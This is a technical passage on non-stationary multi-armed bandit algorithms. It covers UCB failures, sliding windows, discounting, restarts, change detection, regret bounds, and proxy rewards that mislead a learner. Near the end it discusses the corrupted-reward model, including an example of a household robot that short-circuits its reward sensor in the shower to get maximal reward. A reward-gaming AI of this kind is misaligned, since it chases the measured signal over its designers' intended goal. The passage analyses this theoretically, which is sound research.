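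Mendelson and Tadmor therefore use a different example to make UCB fail. All arms give a reward of 0 at first, so UCB alternates among them and their bonuses shrink together. At the breakpoint, arm 1 starts giving a reward of 1 and the others start giving a small reward. If UCB tries one of the others first, it receives slightly more than its estimate and never selects arm 1 again.

Suppose UCB plays two arms for 10,000 rounds, and both pay 0 for the first 1,000. By then, each arm has been played 500 times and has an average of 0 and a bonus of 0.192. From round 1,001, arm 1 pays 1 and arm 2 pays 0.2. The indices are tied, so UCB picks at random. If it picks arm 2, that arm's average rises by 0.0004 and its bonus falls by 0.0002, so its index becomes the higher one. UCB then keeps playing arm 2, whose average climbs towards 0.2 while its index stays above 0.192. Arm 1's index doesn't change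 because UCB isn't playing it. UCB therefore loses 0.8 per round for 9,000 rounds. This happens in half of runs, so the expected loss is 3,600.

The general theorem gives a regret of more than 0.3(1 − 1/K)T whenever the horizon T exceeds 32K ln T, which is about 380 rounds for two arms. As T grows, the guaranteed regret approaches (1 − 1/K)T. The same bound holds for the version of UCB that uses log t in place of log T and so doesn't need the horizon in advance. In that version, the index of an arm that isn't being pulled rises over time, but too slowly to affect the bound within T rounds.

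This example is contrived, because the date of the change and the small reward both have to match the horizon, and the arms have to be exactly tied beforehand. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) shows the problem in a more ordinary simulation. Over 10,000 rounds, two arms give a reward of 1 with fixed probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. A third does so with probability 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when its probability is 0.9. UCB detects the improvement very quickly, because it hasn't played the third arm much and the bonus is still large. But it takes a very long time to return to the first arm after round 5,000. After 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, the third arm would need 8,000 more averaging 0.4 to bring its average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remain. The first arm's bonus shortens the wait, but not by enough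 to make UCB responsive.

In their other simulation, one arm's success probability rises and falls smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9, while the other's stays at 0.5. UCB fails to follow the cycles, as expected, since the first arm's average reward over many full cycles is close to 0.5 and doesn't indicate which arm is better at the moment.

### Low regret under fixed rewards means looking too rarely

Replacing the averages doesn't solve the whole problem, because a learner can't react to a change it hasn't observed. Garivier and Moulines turn this into a lower bound for any algorithm. Take a problem with fixed rewards and one clearly inferior arm. Then alter it so that the inferior arm becomes the best one for a single stretch of rounds and afterwards drops back, which makes two breakpoints. If the stretch falls at a random place, then, provided the algorithm plays the inferior arm neither too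 rarely nor too often,

$$R_{\text{changing}} \times R_{\text{fixed}} \ge c\,T$$

where the two R's are the algorithm's regret on the altered and the original problem. The constant c depends on the arms' rewards and on how hard it is to tell the improved arm's payouts from its old ones. An algorithm with regret of order log T under fixed rewards, such as UCB1, must therefore lose at least order T/log T on some problem with breakpoints.

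The argument depends on how often the algorithm plays the inferior arm. Suppose it does so 50 times in 10,000 rounds, or once every 200 rounds. If the arm improves for 200 rounds, the algorithm will probably try it once or twice at most in that time. One or two noisy rewards aren't enough to detect the improvement, so the algorithm misses the whole stretch. Over a million rounds, logarithmic growth allows only about 75 plays, or one every 13,000 rounds, so the algorithm misses a stretch thousands of rounds long. In general, over T rounds, the missed stretch has length of order T/log T, and the algorithm loses a fixed amount in each round of that stretch.

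T/log T is sublinear, but it grows almost as fast as T. It is about a ninth of the horizon at ten thousand rounds and about a fourteenth at a million. Adding a change detector doesn't avoid the bound, since the detector can only test rewards that the algorithm has collected.

The bound also covers epsilon-greedy with the declining exploration rate that gives logarithmic regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a version with rate $K/(d^2 t)$, where d is smaller than the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. In the two-arm example, the gap is 0.5 before the change. With d = 0.4, the learner collects about 44 zeros from arm 2 in the first half and only about four ones in the second. Because the exploration rate keeps falling, the ones would take more than five million rounds to catch up.

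An algorithm can avoid the T/log T bound by exploring more, but this increases its regret when rewards are fixed. If it explores enough that its regret is of the same order under fixed and changing rewards, both are of order $\sqrt{T}$. Garivier and Moulines conclude that no algorithm can keep both below that order. This limit applies even when the gaps between the arms are large and stay the same, whereas without breakpoints it applies only when the gap may shrink as the horizon grows.

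Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε, by contrast, never stops trying every arm, but its regret grows linearly even when rewards are fixed. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) nevertheless tests only constant values of ε, because an earlier empirical study found no practical advantage in decreasing ε over time.

### Versions of epsilon-greedy with guarantees

In the two-arm example, tuning ε to the horizon is enough to make regret sublinear. With a constant step of 0.1, exploration adds about εT/4 to the regret, and the delay after the change adds about 7/ε. For 10,000 rounds, the sum is smallest when ε is about 0.053, which gives a regret of about 265. With the best ε for each horizon, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. This calculation again assumes rewards without noise and a gap large enough for seven plays to identify the better arm, while a proper guarantee has to cover noisy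 rewards and unknown gaps.

*Efficient Contextual Bandits in Non-stationary Worlds* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2017) proves a guarantee for ADA-GREEDY, a modified epsilon-greedy. The learner sees some information about each visitor before choosing an arm, and is judged against the best rule for using that information from a given finite set. ADA-GREEDY explores at a small constant rate and otherwise follows the rule that has done best since its last restart. In every round it tests whether another rule has done significantly better on recent data. If so, it discards everything and restarts. It also restarts on a schedule, in case the test is slow.

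The guarantee assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that draws are independent, and that the environment is oblivious. The rates depend on the number S of periods with fixed distributions, or on the total variation V, which adds up the largest change in any rule's mean reward from each round to the next. Leaving out logarithms and the number of arms and rules, and taking V to be at least 1, they are:

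| Algorithm | Regret in terms of S | Regret in terms of V |
|---|---|---|
| ADA-GREEDY, tuned to a known S or V | $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ |
| ADA-GREEDY, S and V unknown | $S^{1/2}T^{2/3}$ | $V^{1/2}T^{3/4}$ |
| ADA-BINGREEDY, no tuning | $S^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | $V^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ |

With a fixed number of changes, the $T^{2/3}$ rate matches epsilon-greedy's when nothing changes, so adapting does not worsen the rate. When the designers don't know how much change to expect, ADA-GREEDY's bound becomes useless if changes are frequent. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds once there are about 460 periods. ADA-BINGREEDY avoids this by reserving randomly chosen runs of consecutive rounds for pure exploration and testing for change only there, where the dense exploration makes its tests more sensitive. Its regret is sublinear whenever S or V is, but it is worse than ADA-GREEDY's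 when there are few changes.

These results describe growth rates, and their constants are large. In the two-arm example, with a 5% allowance for failure and restarts scheduled every 5,000 rounds, ADA-GREEDY's test needs more than 20,000 rounds of new data to confirm that arm 2 has gone from 0 to 1, whereas the plain constant step needs 140 rounds. The test needs this much data because it runs in every round over windows of many lengths and must almost never raise a false alarm. At horizons like this one, the algorithm therefore depends on its scheduled restarts, and Luo and colleagues list restarting among the impractical features of their methods.

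*Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (Qi, Guo and Zhu, 2023) comes closer to epsilon-greedy with estimates that favour recent data. Its learner averages only the rewards from the last τ rounds and plays the arm with the highest average, except that it must try any arm it has neglected for too long. The allowed gap between tries either stays constant or grows. If it grows, the learner has to reset it every τ rounds. Otherwise the gap can become longer than the rest of the horizon, and nothing would then make the learner try an arm that had improved, even with averages based on recent rewards.

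If the interval grows exponentially and the number of breakpoints B stays fixed as the horizon T grows, their learner plays a worse arm on the order of $\sqrt{TB}\log T$ times. If the interval is constant or grows linearly, that number grows at a rate of about $T^{3/4}$. To choose τ, the designers have to know roughly how many breakpoints to expect, but not the range or variance of the rewards. They only need to know that extreme rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution, which is always true of bounded rewards.

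The bounds are loose when the smallest gap between the best arm and a worse one is small. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, the bound for a constant interval contains a factor of about 40,000 and exceeds the horizon unless τ is more than a billion rounds. The method does much better in simulation than the bounds suggest. Over 100,000 rounds with five arms and five equal phases, the exponential version was competitive with established algorithms for changing rewards, whereas the same method without a window became erratic at the breakpoints. Qi and colleagues averaged these results over only ten runs.

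Companies that use epsilon-greedy rarely have even guarantees of this kind. Che and McInerney report that these companies mostly set exploration rates ad hoc. The paper's method computes the best schedule of rates for a short campaign, and in its tests it matches or beats the usual rules of thumb. But it assumes that each item's appeal to a given user stays fixed, so it offers no guarantee if tastes shift. Designers can give UCB a limited memory too, but Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no choice of sliding window achieves the best possible regret rate when the reward changes once.

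## What do sliding windows, discounting and restarts guarantee?

A learner that averages each arm's full history can have linear regret after a single change, so the usual remedy is to limit the influence of old rewards. Sliding windows drop rewards past a certain age, discounting gives rewards less weight as they get older, and restarts erase the whole history at intervals. All three methods have proven bounds on dynamic regret, but the bounds depend on how well the designers choose how much history to keep.

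### How the three methods work

Sliding-window UCB computes its averages and bonuses from the last τ rounds only. Let $n_{t,\tau}(a)$ be the number of times the learner played arm a in those rounds, and $\bar{\mu}_{t,\tau}(a)$ the average reward from those plays. In each round the learner plays the arm with the highest index

$$\bar{\mu}_{t,\tau}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \min(\tau,\, t-1)}{n_{t,\tau}(a)}}$$

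An arm with no plays in the window gets an infinite index, so the learner tries it again straight away, however badly it did before. Garivier and Moulines, who introduced the method, allow any constant above 1/2 in place of the 2.

Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, lets old rewards fade. The designers pick a discount factor γ slightly below 1, and a reward that is s rounds old gets a weight of $\gamma^s$. The count and the average become

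$$n_{t,\gamma}(a) = \sum_{s<t} \gamma^{t-s}\,\mathbf{1}[a_s = a], \qquad \bar{\mu}_{t,\gamma}(a) = \frac{1}{n_{t,\gamma}(a)} \sum_{s<t} \gamma^{t-s}\, r_s\,\mathbf{1}[a_s = a]$$

where $r_s$ is the reward in round s, and $\mathbf{1}[a_s = a]$ is 1 if the learner played arm a in that round and 0 otherwise. For rewards between 0 and 1, the index is

$$\bar{\mu}_{t,\gamma}(a) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\xi \log n_{t,\gamma}}{n_{t,\gamma}(a)}}$$

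where $n_{t,\gamma}$ is the sum of the discounted counts over all arms and ξ is a constant above 1/2. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.999 gives a memory of roughly 1,000 rounds.

Discounted UCB shrinks the weight of every past reward in every round, unlike epsilon-greedy with a constant step. An arm that isn't chosen keeps its average, but its discounted count falls, so its bonus grows until the learner tries it again. The method also stores only a count and an average per arm, while a sliding window requires storing the last τ choices and rewards.

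Restarting is the simplest of the three. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm for τ rounds, erases its records and begins again. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi restart Exp3. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, restart MOSS, a version of UCB with a smaller bonus. Under fixed rewards, MOSS has regret of at most $49\sqrt{KT}$. They point out that a restart discards good data along with stale data, so regret builds up quickly just afterwards.

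### What a short window costs

If the two headlines' click rates stay at 0.6 and 0.5, UCB1 shows the worse headline less and less often. Sliding-window UCB can't, because old showings of the worse headline keep dropping out of the window, which raises that headline's bonus again. If the averages always matched the true click rates, the two indices would be equal when the worse headline took up a fixed share of the window.

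| Window | Share of rounds on the worse headline | Clicks lost per million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | about 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | about 8,800 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | about 1,700 |

With a window of 1,000, the site loses five times as many clicks as it would with epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1, once epsilon-greedy has found the better headline.

Longer windows reduce this loss, but after the click rates change, rewards from before the change stay in the window for up to τ rounds and can keep the wrong headline ranked first. If the rates changed ten times in the million rounds, at even intervals, a window of 100,000 rounds would contain outdated rewards almost all the time.

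### Regret when the number of breakpoints is known

Garivier and Moulines put both costs into one bound. Suppose there are B breakpoints, and let Δ be the smallest gap between an arm and the best arm in any round when the two differ. With the index above, and leaving out small terms, the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays that arm while another is better is at most about

$$\frac{8}{\Delta^2}\cdot\frac{T\log\tau}{\tau} + \tau B$$

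Under fixed rewards, UCB1 needs about $8\log T/\Delta^2$ plays of a worse arm to rule it out. A learner with a window of τ rounds has to repeat this about T/τ times, with log τ in place of log T, which gives the first term. The second term allows for τ lost rounds after each breakpoint.

A longer window shrinks the first term and increases the second. Garivier and Moulines choose a window of $2\sqrt{T\log T/B}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{BT\log T}$. For discounted UCB, they set γ to $1 - \tfrac14\sqrt{B/T}$ and get $\sqrt{BT}\log T$, which is slightly worse. When B stays fixed, both methods are within logarithmic factors of the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound.

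These rates require bounded, independent rewards whose distributions stay fixed between breakpoints. The designers have to know T and roughly how B grows with it, and the gap Δ must not shrink as T grows.

The gap also matters a lot at ordinary horizons. With a million rounds and ten breakpoints, the recommended window is about 2,350. If the gap is 0.1, the bound's first term is 2.6 million plays of the worse arm, more than the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. A window of about 28,600 would lower the whole bound to about 573,000 plays, or 57,300 lost clicks if each one lost 0.1 clicks, but the designers would have to know the gap to choose that window.

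### A budget for the total change

A count of breakpoints gives a tiny change the same weight as a complete reversal. If a headline's click rate slides from 0.6 to 0.5 in equal steps over 10,000 rounds, there is a breakpoint in every round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi instead limit the total amount of change with a variation budget V:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a \left|\mu_{t+1}(a) - \mu_t(a)\right| \le V$$

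The slide uses only 0.1 of this budget. In *Hedging the Drift*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) prefer the budget because V can be far below T even when the rewards change in every round.

The best window follows from comparing two errors. If an arm's mean changes by some amount, the learner's estimate can be off by that amount for the next τ rounds, so all the changes together cost on the order of τV. The estimates are also noisy. The K arms share τ observations, and an average of τ/K observations is typically off by about $\sqrt{K/\tau}$, which over T rounds costs $T\sqrt{K/\tau}$. The total is of order

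$$\tau V + T\sqrt{K/\tau}$$

The two terms are equal when $\tau = K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, and each is then $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the number of arms, a million rounds with $V = 10$ give a window of about 2,150 rounds and regret of order 21,500.

| Window | Cost of old rewards | Cost of noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| 2,154 | 21,500 | 21,500 | 43,000 |
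| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |

A window nearly five times too long causes slightly more loss here than one more than twenty times too short. The loss from old rewards grows in proportion to the window's length, while the loss from noise falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of that length, so the shorter window is probably the safer choice when designers are unsure.

Wei and Srivastava prove this rate, without extra logarithmic factors, for MOSS with a sliding window and for MOSS with restarts. Their bound for discounted UCB has an additional factor of log T because discounting never fully removes old rewards. They assume that V and T are known and that rewards are light-tailed, but they also give robust versions of the algorithms for heavy-tailed rewards.

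The constants are large here too. The proof for restarted MOSS bounds total regret by $3\tau V$ plus $49\sqrt{K\tau}$ for each restart period. With two arms, a million rounds and a V of 10, the bound is about 1.4 million, which is more than any algorithm could lose. If V stays at 10, the bound falls below the number of rounds only after about 2.8 million rounds.

### Why no algorithm can do better

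Besbes, Gur and Zeevi also proved a matching lower bound. For any V between 1/K and T/K, every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in some environment within the budget.

Wei and Srivastava sketch the construction, which divides the horizon into periods of $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds, the same length as the best window. Within each period, one arm is better than the rest by $\sqrt{K/\tau}$, where τ is now the length of the period. This gap is the hardest to deal with in τ rounds, so the learner loses about $\sqrt{K\tau}$ before the period ends. Then another arm becomes the best, and what the learner found out no longer helps.

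The example has about 464 periods of 2,154 rounds. The better arm's advantage is only 0.02, so the changes add up to the budget of 10. The learner loses about 46 in each period, or 21,500 altogether. The rate for breakpoints gives the same total, since the square root of (464 × 1,000,000) is about 21,500. The learner loses the most when the budget is spread over many changes, each just small enough to be hard to detect in time.

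### Drift that never slows down

Regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is sublinear only if V grows more slowly than T. If the rewards keep drifting at a constant rate v per round, V is vT and the rate becomes

$$(vT)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} = v^{1/3}\,T$$

The lower bound grows in the same way, so for every algorithm there is an environment with this rate of drift where regret grows linearly. A drift of 10 per million rounds leads to regret of about 0.02 per round, however long the learner plays. Over ten million rounds, V is 100 and the total regret is of order 215,000.

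Garivier and Moulines get a similar result for breakpoints. If breakpoints arrive at a rate of $r$ per round, the regret of sliding-window UCB is at most of order $T\sqrt{r\log(1/r)}$. With one breakpoint every 10,000 rounds on average, this bound is about 3% of the horizon $T$, ignoring constants.

A linear bound can still be useful to designers who expect readers' tastes to keep changing. It gives them an average loss per round and a window that doesn't depend on the horizon. But the loss is proportional to the cube root of v, so halving it requires drift that is eight times slower.

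The lower bound is for the worst environment with a given amount of drift, and many environments with the same drift are easier. For example, if every headline's click rate rises and falls together by the same amount, the best headline never changes, but the movement still counts against the budget.

When the reward is a proxy, V has to cover changes in the proxy means, including any caused by drift in the proxy error. Suppose one headline always satisfies 60% of readers and another always satisfies 50%. The first headline's click rate stays at 0.6, while the second's alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 every 50,000 rounds. A learner that always shows the headline with the higher click rate shows the second one half of the time. Over a million rounds, it has zero proxy regret but satisfies 50,000 fewer readers than if it had always shown the first headline. A well-chosen window brings the learner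 closer to this outcome because it helps the learner track the click rates.

### Why one breakpoint is enough to defeat the window

The rate for breakpoints holds only when the gaps are fixed in advance. Mendelson and Tadmor remove this condition and prove that, for every window between K and T, some problem with at most one breakpoint causes sliding-window UCB a regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\min\left\{T,\ (K\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\right\}$$

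Another algorithm, EXP3.S, has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ on all of these problems. It is a version of Exp3 that gives every arm a small share of the total weight in each round, so no arm's chance of being drawn falls too low to recover. When EXP3.S is tuned to a known number B of changes, its regret bound is of order $\sqrt{BKT\log(KT)}$, even if an opponent chose the rewards in advance.

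The proof of the lower bound uses two problems. In the first, one arm always gives a reward of about $1.5\sqrt{2(K-1)\ln\tau/\tau}$ and the others always give 0. As in the example with the two headlines, the worse arms' bonuses rise as old plays leave the window. The gap in reward is small enough that the learner plays the better arm only when worse arms make up at least 15% of its current window. It therefore keeps making mistakes for the whole horizon, and its regret is of order $T\sqrt{K\ln\tau/\tau}$. A longer window reduces this regret.

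Learners with long windows do badly on the other problem. It resembles the one where UCB1 gets stuck, but here the learner is stuck only until the zeros from before the change begin to leave the window. With two arms and a window of 1,000, the change comes after 38 rounds, and the worse arm's reward rises to about 0.85. In half of runs the learner then loses about 0.15 per round for about 960 rounds, so the expected loss is about 71. In general, the expected loss is at least τ/42.

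The designers have to choose one window τ for both problems. A τ of order $(K\ln T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ minimizes the larger of the two losses, and the regret is then of the same order.

This doesn't contradict Garivier and Moulines, because they keep the gap fixed as the horizon grows, whereas Mendelson and Tadmor let it depend on the horizon and the window. At a million rounds and one breakpoint, Garivier and Moulines's window is about 7,400 rounds, and with two arms the hard gap is about 0.07. If the gap stayed at 0.07 as the horizon grew, regret would eventually follow their $\sqrt{T\log T}$ rate. But the hard gap shrinks as the horizon grows, and the worst-case regret with their window is at least of order $T^{3/4}$. Regret under fixed rewards has two rates for the same reason: $\log T$ for a given gap and $\sqrt{KT}$ for the worst one.

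A sliding window is optimal under a variation budget but not with a single breakpoint. One breakpoint uses at most 1 of the budget, and for $V = 1$ the rate $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is $T^{2/3}$. No algorithm can improve on this rate when the budget may be spread over many small changes. EXP3.S achieves a better rate when there is only one change, but sliding-window UCB still has the $T^{2/3}$ rate.

The theorem doesn't help much in choosing a method. For two arms and a million rounds, it guarantees that sliding-window UCB's regret is at least about 1,500 on some problem, while EXP3.S's upper bound with one change is about 15,400. The horizon must exceed a trillion rounds before the two bounds prove that EXP3.S has lower worst-case regret. In Garivier and Moulines's simulations over 10,000 rounds, sliding-window and discounted UCB performed almost equally well, and both beat EXP3.S, even though EXP3.S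 was tuned to the number of breakpoints. Both also followed the smooth cycles better than EXP3.S did.

### Choosing a window when the drift is unknown

Designers rarely know V in advance, since it depends on changes that haven't happened yet. They can set the window to $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, as if V were 1, but the regret bound is then proportional to V. For a million rounds, the bound is about 100,000 when V is 10 and reaches the number of rounds when V is 100.

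Cheung and colleagues let a second bandit algorithm choose the window. Their method, called bandit-over-bandit, works as follows.

1. It divides the horizon into blocks of about $\sqrt{KT}$ rounds.
2. At the start of each block, Exp3 picks a window from a short list that ranges from a single round to the whole block.
3. Sliding-window UCB starts from scratch and runs with that window until the block ends.
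4. Exp3 receives the block's total reward, rescaled, as the reward for the window it picked.

If we ignore the number of arms, a million rounds divide into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds, with eight window lengths to choose from: 1, 2, 7, 19, 51, 138, 372 and 1,000.

The restarts are essential because they stop the reward for a window from depending on which windows Exp3 picked earlier. That dependence would arise if sliding-window UCB kept its data from one block to the next, and Exp3's guarantee doesn't cover such an adaptive environment.

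The method's regret is of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3} + K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, which matches the best rate when V is large. When V is below about $T^{1/4}$, the second term dominates, because the best window is then longer than a block and Exp3 can't choose it. For example, when V is 10, the best window is 2,154, but the longest Exp3 can choose is 1,000. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) introduced the method with a weaker bound.

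| Method | Needs to know V | Order of regret | For T = 1,000,000 and V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, tuned to V | yes | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 21,500 |
| Sliding window, tuned as if V were 1 | no | $VT^{2/3}$ | 100,000 |
| ADA-BINGREEDY | no | $V^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ | 100,000 |
| Bandit-over-bandit, first version | no | $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 56,200 |
| Bandit-over-bandit, extended version | no | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + T^{3/4}$ | 53,200 |

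The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of arms or features. The bandit-over-bandit bounds assume an oblivious environment, so they don't cover a rival who responds to what the site promotes.

### Testing for changes

An algorithm can match the best rates without knowing in advance how much will change. Cheung and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues (2019) with the $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate for an unknown V, and Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019) with an optimal algorithm for an unknown number of breakpoints. These algorithms restart when they find evidence of a change, so they can keep their data in stable periods.

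Auer, Gajane and Ortner's algorithm, AdSwitch, takes turns playing the arms that may still be best and drops an arm once its rewards are clearly worse. A dropped arm might improve later, so AdSwitch returns to it at random times for a run of test plays. Short runs are enough to detect large changes. Small changes need long runs, which AdSwitch schedules less often because they add more regret and a small change does less harm while undetected. When a test detects a change, the algorithm discards its data and readmits every arm. With B breakpoints, its regret is of order $\sqrt{BKT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

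Wei and Luo's MASTER (2021) adds such tests to an existing algorithm. It runs several copies of the algorithm, some for long periods and some for short periods that start at random times. A copy that starts after a change has no old data, so it can detect an improvement that a long-running copy would miss. MASTER compares the rewards with the copies' optimistic estimates and restarts everything if they are inconsistent. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms, its regret is the smaller of $\sqrt{BT}$ and $V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}$, and it doesn't need B or V as an input. The same construction works for linear bandits and for reinforcement learning, where actions also affect the situations the learner faces later.

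Both B and V can still make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose one headline's click rate stays at 0.6 while another's jumps between 0.1 and 0.3 every day. B and V both keep growing, but a learner that has found the better headline never needs to switch. Suk and Kpotufe (2022) therefore count only significant shifts. A significant shift occurs once every arm has had some stretch of rounds since the previous shift in which its regret exceeds about $\sqrt{K}$ times the square root of the stretch's length, so no shift is counted while one arm remains a safe choice. Their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{KLT}$ up to logarithms, where L is the number of periods separated by significant shifts, and it doesn't need to know L. In the example L is 1, so the regret is of the same order as if the rewards had never changed.

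Mendelson and Tadmor report that Chen, Yang and Zhang (2025) prove matching upper and lower bounds for a benchmark that ranges from the single best arm to the best arm in each round.

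## Can a learner tell a changed world from a changed measure?

Windows, discounting, restarts and change tests all respond to changes in the observed reward. A proxy reward can change because an arm has become better or worse, or because the proxy's error has changed. A learner that sees only the proxy reacts the same way in both cases.

In the earlier two-arm example, arm 1 always gives 0.5, and arm 2's signal jumps from 0 to 1 after 5,000 of the 10,000 rounds. Suppose instead that arm 2's true reward stays at 0 and a measurement fault causes the jump. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 receives the same signals as before, so it makes the same choices, but arm 1 is now the best arm in every round.

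A learner that uses a plain average of all rewards keeps playing arm 1 almost to the end. It tries arm 2 in about 500 exploratory rounds and loses 0.5 each time, or about 250 in total. In roughly half of runs it switches to arm 2 shortly before the end, which raises the average loss to about 320. A learner that uses a constant step of 0.1 switches to arm 2 about 140 rounds after the jump, plays that worthless arm in 95% of the remaining rounds, and loses about 2,440.

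| Learner | Loss if arm 2 really improves | Loss if only the measure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, average of all rewards | about 2,430 | about 320 |
| Epsilon-greedy, constant step of 0.01 | about 870 | about 1,880 |
| Epsilon-greedy, constant step of 0.1 | about 310 | about 2,440 |
| UCB1 | about 230 | about 2,330 |

The three versions of epsilon-greedy now rank in the opposite order. The plain average does well here only because it is slow to adjust, and it is just as slow when the improvement is real. For each version, its losses in the two cases add up to 2,750, so a faster estimate reduces one loss by as much as it increases the other.

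### Two worlds with the same observations

No algorithm can avoid this trade-off. In the real-change world, arm 2 truly improves, while in the false-signal world only its signal jumps. Whatever arms a learner plays, it observes the same rewards in both worlds, so its choices follow the same distribution in both.

Let N be the expected number of times the learner plays arm 2 in the second half. In the real-change world it loses 0.5 whenever it plays arm 1 in that half. In the false-signal world it loses 0.5 whenever it plays arm 2. Therefore

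$$R_{\text{real}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{T}{2} - N\right), \qquad R_{\text{false}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} N, \qquad R_{\text{real}} + R_{\text{false}} \ge \tfrac{T}{4}$$

At least one of the two regrets is T/8 or more, which is 1,250 over 10,000 rounds. This holds even if the learner knows the horizon, when the jump happens and the full description of both worlds.

A learner that plays arm 1 throughout the first half and chooses an arm by coin flip in each round of the second half loses exactly T/8 in both worlds. It does not use its observations, but no learner can achieve a smaller worst-case loss across the two worlds.

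The same calculation works for noisy rewards and smaller gaps. Suppose one headline always gets clicks from 50% of visitors and satisfies 50%. A second headline's click rate rises from 40% to 60% halfway through 10,000 visitors, and its satisfaction rate either rises with it or stays at 40%. For the last 5,000 visitors, the second headline's satisfaction rate is then 10 percentage points above the first's in one world and 10 points below it in the other. The losses in the two worlds add up to at least 500 satisfied visitors, so any algorithm loses at least 250 in one of them.

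The guarantees for tracking methods still hold in the false-signal world, because a learner that quickly moves to arm 2 has very low proxy regret.

### Why detection and exploration don't help

A change detector such as the one in AdSwitch or MASTER correctly reports a change in the signal whether the world or the measure changed, and a more sensitive detector reports it sooner in both cases. The observations are equally likely under either explanation, so a Bayesian learner's odds between the two stay at their prior value.

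More exploration solves the problem behind Garivier and Moulines's lower bound, in which a learner misses an improvement because it seldom plays the arm. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its learner follows the policy that a simulator recommends and refits the simulator to the results. If the response to some other action drifts, no amount of refitting will reveal the drift, but trying that action would. More exploration does not help in the false-signal world, because trying arm 2 only produces more of the faulty signal. A learner could observe both arms' signals in all 10,000 rounds and still not know which arm was better.

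The theory of partial monitoring makes this precise. It covers problems in which the learner receives some feedback after each action but doesn't see its loss. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) classifies all such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes by the best achievable worst-case regret. This regret is zero, of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, of order $T^{2/3}$, or linear in $T$, and the paper calls problems in the linear class hopeless.

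Their example of a hopeless problem has two actions and two outcomes, like a spam filter that labels each message and never learns whether it was right. Labelling a message "spam" instead of "not spam" changes the loss by −1 if the message is spam and by +1 if it isn't. The feedback is identical in all cases, so any estimate the filter computes from it has the same value for both kinds of message and cannot match both differences. Regret grows linearly whenever the feedback from all the actions together is too poor to estimate the loss differences that decide which action is best.

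The same problem becomes solvable if the filter has a third action, "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals what the message was. The achievable regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ if c is above 1/2, and about $\sqrt{T}$ if c is positive but no more than 1/2. An informative action can therefore be useful even if it is never the best action. The two-arm example lacks such an action, because both arms give the same feedback in both worlds.

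### The corrupt reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version of the two-world result. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state has a reward. A bandit is the special case in which each arm leads to a state of its own. They add a corruption function $C_s$ for each state s, which converts the true reward into the one the agent observes:

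$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

$\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward of state s and $\hat{R}(s)$ is the observed reward, both between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The corruption function maps every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works.

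Regret in this model is how much less true reward a policy collects than a policy that knows the environment. Everitt and colleagues' No Free Lunch theorem shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof gives each environment a mirror image.

1. Replace the true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ by $1 - \dot{R}(s)$, and the corruption function $C_s(x)$ by $C_s(1 - x)$. The two changes cancel, so the observed rewards stay the same.
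2. The agent therefore behaves identically in both environments. If it earns a total true reward of G over t rounds in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image.
3. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original. The highest total in the mirror image is t − m.
4. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. The two add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of that.
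5. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original. Choosing the environment where this difference is largest proves the theorem.

The remaining factor of two can come from randomising. Suppose one of two arms has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, and the observations don't show which is which. Over T rounds, always playing the same arm has a worst-case regret of T, while flipping a coin has an expected regret of T/2. Without further assumptions, no policy can guarantee less regret here than the coin flip, which ignores the observed rewards.

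Distrusting high reward readings doesn't solve the problem for the robot in the shower. If it leaves to bake cakes, its observations fit equally well with a world in which the shower reward is correct and the cake reward is corrupt.

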